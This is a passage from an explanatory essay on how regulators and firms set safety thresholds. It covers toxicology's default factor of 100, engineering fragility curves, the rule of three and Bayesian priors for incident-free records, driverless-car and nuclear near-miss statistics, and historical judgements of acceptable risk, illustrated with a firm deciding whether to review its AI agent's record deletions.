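A dose that is tolerable for a rat may harm a person, so regulators usually divide the starting dose by 100. EFSA applies the same factor whether that dose is a NOAEL or a BMDL. In the thyroid example, dividing the BMDL by 100 gives a limit of 0.021 mg per kilogram a day, which would round to 0.02 under EFSA's rules.

The factor of 100 predates most of the evidence for it. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces it to Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who proposed it in 1954. They chose the number arbitrarily, intending it to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the combined action of several chemicals in food. An international expert committee adopted it a few years later. By the early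 1980s, regulators no longer included combined action and explained the factor as 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people.

Toxicologists later divided each factor of 10 into one part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and another for how strongly the body reacts to it. The animal-to-human factor became 4 × 2.5, and the human factor became 3.16 × 3.16. Data on a particular chemical can replace one part. If people and rats turn out to remove a chemical equally well, for example, the 4 becomes 1 and the total falls from 100 to 25. The toxicologist Andrew Renwick, who developed the original split, chose values that multiplied to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

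Later data partly supported the factor. Small animals process many chemicals faster for their weight than people do, and correcting for this alone typically takes a factor of about 7 for mice, 4 for rats and 1.4 for dogs. A factor of 10 therefore leaves much less room for other differences when the data come from mice than when they come from dogs. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 cancer drugs. For 37% of the drugs, the toxic dose in mice was more than 10 times the highest dose that patients could tolerate. For dogs, the figure was 3%. Cancer patients are unusually frail and these drugs are unusually toxic, so the percentages may not apply to food chemicals.

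Estimates of how often the full factor of 100 is too small range from under 5% of chemicals to nearly 40%, depending on the data and the statistical assumptions. Martin and colleagues' own calculation gives 15–20% for limits based on rats. That calculation mostly reflects healthy adults, so it leaves out groups such as newborn babies, whose bodies remove many drugs slowly. On this evidence, 100 is a reasonable middle value, though people often treat it as a worst case.

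*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* argues that these factors are not arbitrary, because regulators adjust them to the available data and some subjects permit only approximate answers. This fairly describes how regulators use the factors today, but it doesn't show that 100 is the right value for a chemical without such data.

EFSA reconsidered the factor of 100 in October 2026. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Hougaard Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) kept it but recommended that an international group of experts examine its scientific basis. Regulators around the world use the same factor, so EFSA did not want to change it alone.

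### Stacking factors too high or too low

Regulators can add more factors when a study has other gaps. EFSA recommends a factor of 2 if a study lasted about 90 days and the limit has to cover a lifetime. If even the lowest dose caused harm and researchers can't fit a benchmark dose, EFSA recommends a factor equal to the spacing between doses. For a 90-day rat study with fourfold spacing, harm at every dose and no benchmark dose, the total would be 100 × 2 × 4, or 800.

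Multiplying cautious factors can make the total far more cautious than any one of them. Suppose there are four independent sources of doubt, and a factor of 10 is enough for 95% of chemicals on each. Assume also that the typical chemical needs no adjustment and that the required factors follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The four factors multiply to 10,000, but few chemicals are extreme in all four ways at once, so a total of 100 would cover 95% of chemicals. With two sources of doubt, a total of 26 would cover 95%, and 100 would cover 99%.

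The same arithmetic shows why the actual factor of 100 covers less than 99%. In the data that Martin and colleagues used, the typical chemical tested in rats needs a factor of about 15. Much of the 100 therefore accounts for ordinary differences, and only the rest provides a margin.

Two factors can also correct for the same thing. Rats grow during a study, so a fixed concentration in their feed gives them less of the chemical per kilogram of body weight as time passes. In work that Hougaard Bennekou and colleagues cite, this explained much of the apparent difference between 90-day and lifetime studies. A regulator who corrected the doses for growth and then applied a full factor for duration would partly count the same effect twice.

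A stack can be too low if it omits something important. The factor of 2 for duration isn't enough for a chemical that builds up in the body. Some people inherit a slow version of an enzyme that breaks down many drugs, and protecting 99% of them can take a factor of up to 52, where the default allows 3.16. The stack also omits combined exposure. If 100 chemicals each harm 0.01% of people independently, together they harm about 1%. A limit on each chemical can't prevent this, just as the gates on individual purchase orders in Mohammadi's simulation couldn't limit the company's total loss.

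### Fragility curves

Engineers use a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a structure suffers a particular kind of damage at each level of force. The usual formula is

P(damage at x) = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β),

where x is the force, θ is the median damage level and β is the spread. Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve that lies below it. At x = θ the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%. A small β means that most structures fail at similar levels, while a large β means that some fail much earlier than others.

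Toxicologists use the same curve. One of the eight curves in EFSA's method is Φ(ln b + d ln x), which is identical if d = 1/β and ln b = −ln θ/β. Both fields must therefore estimate the low end of a curve from observations that lie mostly higher up, before anyone adds a safety factor.

Take an invented town in which half the chimneys suffer damage when the ground moves at 50 mm per second, so θ = 50. To find the level at which a share p suffers damage, rearrange the formula to

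x = θ × exp(βz),

where z is the point on the bell curve with a share p below it. For 1%, z is −2.326. If β is 0.4, the 1% damage level is 50 × exp(−0.93), or about 19.7 mm per second. Other values of p and β give these levels:

| Share of chimneys damaged | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 29.9 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.1% | 14.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

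The three curves agree at the median and differ more as damage becomes rarer. At a 1% probability of damage, the highest level is 2.5 times the lowest, and at 0.1% it is 3.4 times. The safe level therefore depends mostly on the tail of the curve, where engineers have the fewest observations.

A small test can't show which curve is right. Suppose engineers shake 20 chimneys at 20 mm per second and none is damaged. This would happen about 80% of the time if β were 0.4, but also 27% of the time if it were 0.6 and 7% if it were 0.8. Someone who concluded from this result that β was 0.4 could set the threshold for a 1% damage rate at about 20 mm per second when the true rate there was 6% or even 13%.

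The shape of the curve is also an assumption. A log-logistic curve, which has heavier tails, can match the β = 0.4 column exactly at 50% and 10%. It then puts the 1% level at 17.1 instead of 19.7, and the 0.1% level at 10.0 instead of 14.5. Only observations of rare damage could show which curve is correct.

Uncertainty about the median lowers the 1% level. Suppose chimneys vary with a β of 0.4, and engineers' uncertainty about θ is equivalent to a spread of 0.45. If the two are independent, the combined spread is √(0.4² + 0.45²), or about 0.6, and the 1% level falls from 19.7 to about 12. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* makes the same point about safety factors. If nobody knows exactly how chemicals vary, it takes a larger factor to cover the same share of them.

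An operator who knows only the median and a fixed safety factor can't tell how much damage the resulting threshold allows, because the damage rate also depends on β. For example, dividing the median by 4 gives a threshold of 12.5 mm per second, at which the damage rate is about 0.03% if β is 0.4, 1% if it is 0.6 and 4% if it is 0.8.

### What a damage onset leaves undecided

A fragility curve can show that 1% of chimneys will be damaged at one level and 0.1% at another, but not which of those rates a regulator should accept. The choice is harder to see in toxicology, where the World Health Organization defined an acceptable daily intake as one "without appreciable risk" and regulators never gave that phrase a binding number. Martin and colleagues report that experts generally take it to mean a risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million people. They add that nobody can tell whether existing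 limits achieve this, so calling a limit cautious depends on an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

Dividing by 100 can make the remaining risk look smaller than it is. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* distinguishes factors that reduce the projected risk from those that only move from one dose-response curve to another. The animal-to-human factor only moves between curves. If people really are 10 times as sensitive as rats, dividing by 10 gives the average person the same risk as the rats. If some people are another 10 times as sensitive, the second factor of 10 only offsets that difference. At the final limit, their risk could be as high as the rats' risk at the starting dose, which is up to 10% for a BMDL.

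The level at which damage begins in one population may not hold for another. The lethal dose of the most toxic dioxin differs by up to 10,000 times between hamsters and guinea pigs, so anyone who tested only hamsters and applied a factor of 10 between species would not have protected guinea pigs. Cats lack much of one chemical pathway that other animals use to remove certain substances, so EFSA may apply an extra factor of 5 to protect them. Buildings also differ, so fragility curves developed for one group of buildings may not fit another. Regulators used Dutch curves for British houses near fracking sites.

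The firm in the deletion example would face the same problem if it tried to find out how long a customer could manage without a missing record. A car rental company, such as one of PocketOS's customers, may lose business within minutes, while a company that sends a monthly newsletter might not notice for weeks. A threshold set from a curve fitted to the newsletter company's experience would be dangerous for the car rental company.

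A weighted index has no damage onset until someone has matched its values to observed outcomes. So before calling 0.70 on its automation index the start of damage, a bank needs evidence that harm becomes more common at about that value. To get it, the bank would have to record the index for many automated jobs, count how many in each range went wrong, and fit a curve to the results. If few jobs had gone wrong, the estimated onset could be as uncertain as in EFSA's badly spaced simulation.

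## What can a short or empty incident record show?

The firm in the deletion example has logged 400 deletions and found none of them wrong. Its break-even probability for review is 4% with a backup and 0.2% without one. In either case, the firm can use the log to justify skipping review only if the log rules out every error rate above the threshold.

### The rule of three

Suppose each deletion has the same chance p of being wrong and mistakes are independent. As with the groups of animals in which none fell ill, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is the one that gives n clean deletions in a row a 5% chance:

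(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

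For the firm, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/400, or 0.75%. That is below the 4% threshold but above the 0.2% one, which would take 3/0.002, or 1,500, deletions without a mistake to meet. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the break-even probability, would get through 1,500 deletions without a mistake only 22% of the time. After one mistake, the firm would need about 2,370 deletions in total to support the same claim.

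The 95% means that if the agent's true rate were above 0.75%, a clean log of 400 would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%, because that chance also depends on what the firm had reason to believe before it started the log.

The rule also bounds only the average error rate, so the risk of a particular deletion can be higher. Suppose one deletion in 20 involves two accounts that a customer has merged, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong and makes no other mistakes. The log would contain about 20 such deletions, and there is about a 12% chance that the agent would get all 20 right. Its average error rate is only 0.5%, but it has a 10% chance of getting the next merged-account deletion wrong, which is too high to skip review even with a backup.

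The firm can still use the log to check whether its scores are too high, but not whether they are too low. If the 400 scores averaged 2%, there should have been about eight mistakes. The chance of seeing none would be about 3 in 10,000, so the scores would almost certainly be too high. If they averaged 0.05%, a clean log would be unsurprising, but it would also occur 45% of the time if the true average were 0.2%.

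*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several of these bounds together makes the total too pessimistic. Suppose each deletion has three steps, and each step has run 400 times without failing. The three 95% bounds add up to 2.25%, but if the combined failure rate were that high, the chance of three clean records would be about 1 in 8,000. The 95% bound on the combined rate is about 0.75%, the same as for each step.

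### When the prior determines the answer

The break-even calculation needs an expected error rate, so using an upper bound would overstate the loss. An upper bound can also make a danger look smaller, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after the same test had cleared about 13,000 babies. By the rule of three, the rate of false positives could be as high as 3 in 13,000. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so at that rate the probability that Casey had it was just under 2%. At the expected rate, which Winkler and his colleagues put at 1 in 14,000, the probability was 5.3%, about three times as high.

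To get an expected rate from a record with no incidents, statisticians combine the record with a prior. The usual prior for an error rate is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. It is equivalent to having already seen a mistakes in a + b actions. After r mistakes in n more actions, the expected rate is

(a + r) / (a + b + n).

Two priors are common among people who want to assume as little as possible. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. After 0 mistakes in 400 deletions, the expected rates are

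uniform: 1/402 ≈ 0.25%

Jeffreys: 0.5/401 ≈ 0.125%.

These estimates are on either side of 0.2%, so the firm should review a typical deletion that has no backup if it uses the uniform prior, and let it run if it uses the Jeffreys prior. Nearly all of the difference comes from the extra half of an imaginary mistake that the uniform prior adds to the record. With more data, the choice of prior would hardly matter. After 10 mistakes in 4,000 deletions, the estimates would be 0.27% and 0.26%.

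Both priors also put half their weight on error rates above 50%, which nobody would expect from an agent that a firm was willing to deploy. Winkler and his co-authors therefore recommend a prior based on real information. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old substance causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. They instead choose a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the expected rate falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.11%.

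Very little of this apparently strong evidence that the new agent is safer than the old one comes from the patient data. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The chosen prior already implied about an 89% chance that the new agent was safer. Someone who set a safety threshold from the final figure would mostly be relying on the prior's assumption that the new agent was probably safer, and that assumption isn't obvious from the two numbers used to choose the prior.

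### Using only what can be defended

Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that a complete prior usually specifies more than anyone knows. An engineer may have good reason to be 90% confident that a failure rate is below some level, but no basis for choosing the exact shape of the prior above and below that level. When few or no failures have been observed, that shape can determine the result. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits the engineer's partial statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Lorenzo Strigini and others had earlier applied the method to systems such as nuclear protection software.

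Let θ be the confidence, before any operation, that the error rate is no higher than a target ε. The firm wants to claim that the rate is below a looser limit p. If there have been no mistakes, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad agent is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n clean actions, the confidence that the rate is below p is therefore at least

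θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the firm tested its agent before launch, has some confidence that the error rate is at most 0.05%, and wants to show that it is below 0.2%.

| Confidence before launch | Confidence after 400 clean deletions | Clean deletions needed for 95% confidence | Highest expected error rate after 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | about 500 | 0.06% |
| 50% | 65% | about 1,960 | 0.12% |
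| 10% | 17% | about 3,420 | 0.32% |

Compared with the rule of three, a firm that starts with 90% confidence needs a third as many clean deletions, and one that starts with 10% needs more than twice as many. In the top row, the log raises confidence only from 90% to 94%, so anyone who doubts the pre-launch tests should doubt the conclusion too.

The last column needs a different worst-case prior. Zhao and his co-authors warn that the worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another, and that reusing it makes the answer too optimistic. In the bottom row, reusing the worst-case prior for the confidence claim would give an expected error rate of 0.17%, so the firm would skip review. The true worst case is 0.32%, so the firm should not skip review.

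To estimate θ, they suggest asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks proved sound after long use. A new kind of AI agent may have no such history, in which case the firm has to rely on expert estimates. The choice of ε also matters, because this partial belief can't support any claim stricter than ε, however long the clean record is.

### Borrowing from another setting

The firm may know of a similar agent elsewhere. Suppose another company has recorded 10 wrong deletions in 2,000. The firm could ignore those figures or treat them as its own, but neither seems right if the two companies are alike in some ways and different in others. The power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, covers the cases in between. As *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, it raises the likelihood of the older data to a power w between 0 and 1. For simple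 counts, this is the same as multiplying the other company's mistakes and actions by w. With the Jeffreys prior, the firm's expected error rate is

(0.5 + 10w) / (401 + 2,000w).

| Weight on the other company's record | What the record counts as | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.125% |
| 0.1 | 1 mistake in 200 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 10 mistakes in 2,000 | 0.44% |

The decision changes at a weight of about 0.05. If the firm thinks 20 of the other company's deletions are worth more as evidence than one of its own, the expected rate is above 0.2%, and the firm should review typical deletions that have no backup. Managers may find it easier to judge whether the weight is above 0.05 than to choose an exact value.

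The weight makes the other company's record count as less evidence but leaves its error rate at 0.5%. This is suitable when the firm doesn't know how the two settings differ. If the firm knows that its own agent makes about half as many mistakes, for example because it runs an extra check, it should first lower the other company's rate to match and then discount the evidence for any remaining doubt.

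Using a normalized power prior to estimate how much weight to give data from another setting biases the estimate towards ignoring that data. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves for a common family of models that, as data accumulates, the estimated weight goes to zero if the two settings differ at all and doesn't settle at one even if they are identical. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) likewise finds that complete discounting is possible but complete pooling is not.

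A more basic problem is that the firm's 400 deletions contain little information about the weight. If its error rate were the same 0.5% as the other company's, it would still have a 13% chance of a clean log. The firm has to justify the weight with facts about the two settings, such as whether they use the same model, give it the same permissions, delete the same kinds of record and define a wrong deletion in the same way. Earlier pairs of companies that both went on to build up long records would be even better evidence, because the firm could check which weight would have predicted one company's record from the other's. Without such pairs, the firm has to choose the weight rather than estimate it. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), how much to borrow has been an open question since Ibrahim and Chen introduced the method.

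The same problem arises whenever a developer updates an AI system, since the record covers only the old version. Zhao's team considers a driverless car that has covered 69 million miles without a death, which in their model is just enough to claim with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If engineers are certain that a new version is no worse, it needs no further driving to support the same claim. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

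That last figure seems wrong, because evidence about the old version ought to help. It comes from starting with 90% confidence that the old version had met a demanding safety target, but only an 80% chance that the new version is at least as good. Engineers who have direct evidence about the new version, such as tests of the changed parts, should include it. The calculation still shows that a small doubt about an update can add tens of millions of miles of testing.

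### Targets that testing can't reach

The firm can collect 1,500 clean deletions in about a month at its expected volume, but stricter limits soon become impractical to verify. For a deletion that could destroy a $10 million firm, the break-even probability was 2 in a million. By the rule of three, the firm would need 1.5 million clean deletions to show that the agent meets this limit, which would take 75 years. Checking them at $20 each would cost $30 million, three times what the firm is worth.

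Software that controls aircraft or reactors has to meet much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

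They also examine ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have several teams write the program separately and combine their outputs by vote. This gives very low failure rates if the versions fail independently, but confirming that independence at such low rates would take the same enormous amount of testing.

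Running the tests faster than real time can work for slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day and can process ten a second could meet the target after 1.3 years of testing. A deletion agent is slow in this sense, so the firm could replay past requests in a copy of its database. Somebody still has to decide whether each result is right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program.

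Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that, with no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of failing in the next period of the same length. This matches the result for the deletion log under the uniform prior, where 400 clean deletions leave about a 50% chance of a mistake in the next 400.

### What driverless cars have shown

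Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that demonstrating the reliability of driverless cars would take millions and possibly billions of miles of driving. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least this safe takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. Showing with the same confidence that it is 20% safer could take about 5 billion miles, because the test must distinguish between two similar rates.

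Conservative Bayesian inference greatly changes the first figure. In calculations by Zhao and his co-authors, 69 million miles are enough for someone who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, while someone who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The method requires far more miles once deaths occur. With 43 deaths, even someone who began 90% confident would need 79 billion miles to support the claim that the cars are 20% safer.

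Waymo, which runs the largest of these services in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. This implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

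The evidence arrived sooner than the 2016 calculation might suggest because serious injuries are far more common than deaths and the difference in the comparison was large. It doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the comparison counts them together with serious injuries. A car could in principle avoid most injuries and still have a rare fault that kills people.

The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. Waymo says that its current cities have little snow, so neither its own data nor the human figures include much driving in it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are similarly cautious because the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Anyone using the record to set a safety threshold for a snowy city has to decide how much to discount it.

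### Learning from near misses

Severe accidents at nuclear plants are so rare that regulators have to learn from events that stopped short of one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for accident precursors, which are events that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate the probability that an event would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. If safety equipment was out of action for a time, they instead calculate how much that raised the probability of core damage.

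The programme counts broken or unavailable equipment as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. For a sudden event, such as a loss of outside power, the threshold can be higher and depends on the plant. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana that carried a 6 in a million chance of core damage. The programme didn't count the fire because the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million, but it did count a power loss at the South Texas plant that carried a 4 in a million chance.

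In 2024, plant operators filed 165 event reports. Analysts set aside 141 after a first look, studied the other 24 more closely and classed nine as precursors. Inspectors found a tenth, a failed emergency generator for which the operator had filed no report. Over the decade, the NRC had 74 precursors to study and no core damage accidents.

However, counting near misses equally would be misleading. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each of them added about 67 times as much as each of the others. A plant could halve its number of near misses and still become more dangerous if the remaining ones were worse.

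Small counts also make trends hard to detect, so a real increase could easily be missed. Hunter finds no significant increase over the decade and takes this as a sign that the industry's risk management is working. But the last three years had 16 precursors involving failed emergency generators, equal to the highest three-year total in the programme's history, and the statistical test still showed no trend in them.

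The firm can treat each wrong deletion that it reverses from a backup as a precursor to a permanent loss. Suppose it has reversed ten, and one backup in 20 fails. The expected number of permanent losses is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5, which is more informative than a record showing no data loss. The weak point is the one-in-20 failure rate, because the NRC has detailed models of how each plant's safety systems can fail together, and the firm may have nothing similar for its backups.

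### Missing reports and missing denominators

The calculations so far assume that people notice every incident and know the total number of actions. Public records of AI incidents often satisfy neither assumption. General collections, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news coverage and don't count how often people used the systems without trouble. A rise in entries could mean that AI systems are failing more often, that more people are using them or that journalists are paying more attention.

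Even mandatory incident reports may omit the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an insurers' research institute, explains that companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drove, or whether a person was driving for some of them. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the other companies do not. In the reports from 2021 to 2024, researchers found 89 crashes involving Waymo cars and 50 involving cars from its former rival Cruise that were serious enough for a person to report to the police. Cruise's lower count doesn't show that its cars were safer. If they had driven a tenth as far as Waymo's, their crash rate would have been more than five times as high.

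The number of reported crashes also depends on the reporting rules. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then incidents that weren't real crashes, didn't happen on public roads or occurred while the automation was off. They judged that a person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. A drop in reported crashes after the amendment could therefore be mistaken for an improvement in the cars when it came from the change in the rules.

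Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, so comparing the raw figures would make driverless cars look worse than they are. After adjusting for the differences, IIHS found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, they had 4% more.

The firm can include under-reporting in the rule of three. If it learns of only a share d of its wrong deletions, then 400 deletions with no known mistakes are worth only 400d fully checked ones, and the upper bound becomes

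p ≈ 3 / (400d).

If half of all mistakes come to light, the bound doubles to 1.5%, and the firm needs 3,000 clean deletions to get below 0.2%. If one in five comes to light, the bound is 3.75%. The log meets even the 4% threshold only if the firm hears about at least 19% of its mistakes. That is far from certain if the firm relies on complaints, because a customer who has closed an account may never notice that the agent also deleted the wrong record. A gate can hide mistakes too, since nobody sees what would have happened if the deletions it stopped had gone ahead. To raise d, the firm could check a random sample of completed deletions against the customers' original requests. A few hundred deletions checked this way would be better evidence than several thousand that drew no complaints.

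## How much harm has been tolerated before, and does that settle what is acceptable?

The managers in the deletion example still have to choose a tolerance, and they can't derive it from incident records. They could start from how much harm people have tolerated in other settings. Regulators of nuclear plants, factories and aircraft have all done this, and the limits they set are based on some data and a good deal of convention.

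### Reading acceptable risk from statistics

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr asked, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, whether accident statistics could show how much risk a society accepts. He assumed that people had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar activities. For each activity he estimated deaths per hour of exposure and the dollar value of the benefit, based on either what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income. As Otway and Cohen explain in *Revealed Preferences* (1975), this method is meant to infer preferences from records of past decisions rather than by asking people directly in a survey.

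Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit, such as living with electric power. He also found that accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. He applied the same reasoning to new technology. Conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and Starr used that figure as a yardstick for nuclear power.

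Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues argued in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) that a risk people have lived with isn't necessarily one they accepted. They may not have known about it, especially if it came from a chemical that takes decades to cause cancer. They may have had no alternative, like a family that can't afford to move away from a coal plant. Or the people who profited may have made the decision for everyone else. In all three cases the death statistics look the same as they would if everyone had agreed.

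Fischhoff and his colleagues also asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought current risks were too high, and they saw little relation between an activity's current risk and its benefit. However, the risk levels they said they would accept were higher for more beneficial activities. They therefore agreed with Starr that benefits can justify risk, but disagreed that society had already found the right balance.

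That group was small and unrepresentative, and its answers had no consequences for its members. Someone who says in a survey that driving should be ten times safer may still refuse to drive more slowly. Past choices at least had consequences, which is the best reason to consult them. Avoiding one danger also usually means accepting another, as Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), points out in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988).

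Past harm is more useful for questioning a stated tolerance than for setting one. Suppose the firm's clerks lost two customer records a year before the agent took over, and nobody changed anything. A manager who now says that no loss is acceptable should explain why the agent has to meet a stricter standard. But the clerks' record doesn't show that two a year is acceptable either, because the customers may never have found out. Researchers in the fracking debate have used a tolerance inferred from earthquakes that British communities have lived through, and the same doubt applies to it.

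### Farmer's curve and the size of an accident

Starr's method produces one rate for each activity, but one accident that kills 100 people may be less tolerable than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Two years before Starr's article, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority had proposed a limit that depends on the size of the accident. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, he measured the size of a reactor accident by how much radioactive iodine it would release. He drew a line on a graph of size against yearly frequency, and designers had to keep accidents below it.

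The slope of such a line is a value judgement. If both axes are logarithmic and the slope is −1, an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare, so frequency multiplied by size stays constant. Farmer used a slope of −1.5, which requires the larger accident to be about 32 times as rare. In 1980 an advisory committee to the NRC showed a milder aversion to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 100 people would then count as much as about 251 (100¹·²) accidents that each killed one person. The reactor company General Atomic used a slope of −1 for property damage, which it considered consistent with normal commercial practice.

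Britain based one point on its own line on the risk at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which had several large industrial sites close to housing. HSE studied how likely the sites were to cause a major accident. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains that Parliament discussed the results and that ministers judged the risk just tolerable after safety improvements. HSE then proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

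This limit is partly historical, since ministers let the sites operate. But HSE's earlier report had attached the same 1 in 5,000 to a different size of accident, one with more than 1,500 casualties. Anyone who extends the limit to accidents of other sizes must also choose a slope. For 500 deaths, a slope of −1 gives 1 in 50,000 a year and a slope of −1.5 gives about 1 in 158,000.

A line can rule out a particular accident whose expected harm is above a preset limit, which is the use that Beninson and Lindell describe in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*. It doesn't by itself limit the total risk, since a plant with 20 possible accidents just below the line carries twice the risk of a plant with ten. To work out the risk to people nearby, someone has to add up all the accidents the line permits. Beattie (1975) did this for a reactor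 that just met Farmer's line, and suggested that even the most exposed person would face a negligible risk.

### Where four official limits came from

For decades, US regulators licensed reactors without stating how much risk they were accepting. Within two months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the advisory committee recommended numerical goals. The first trial version used coal as a benchmark. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, and it proposed limiting a nuclear plant to 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. Fischhoff's objection applies here too, because the people breathing the coal pollution had never agreed to it.

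The final goals of 1986 instead compared the risks from a plant with background death rates, which are known from data. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first limit was about 5 in 10 million a year.

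The 0.1% is a choice. NRC commissioners thought it low enough that a plant's neighbours would have "no special concern", and added that a risk above 0.1% wouldn't necessarily be significant. Others had proposed different numbers for the same society. In 1981 Starr suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year, arguing that people normally accept that much risk in daily life, while an industry body suggested 1 in 100,000.

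The commissioners also had to choose whose risk to average. A trial version of the cancer goal covered everyone within 50 miles of a plant. Most of the radiation would reach people much closer, so including distant residents would have lowered the average risk without making anyone safer. The role of the goals later changed. NRC (1998) notes that the commissioners told staff in 1990 to use them to define "how safe is safe enough", an instruction that isn't in the 1986 statement.

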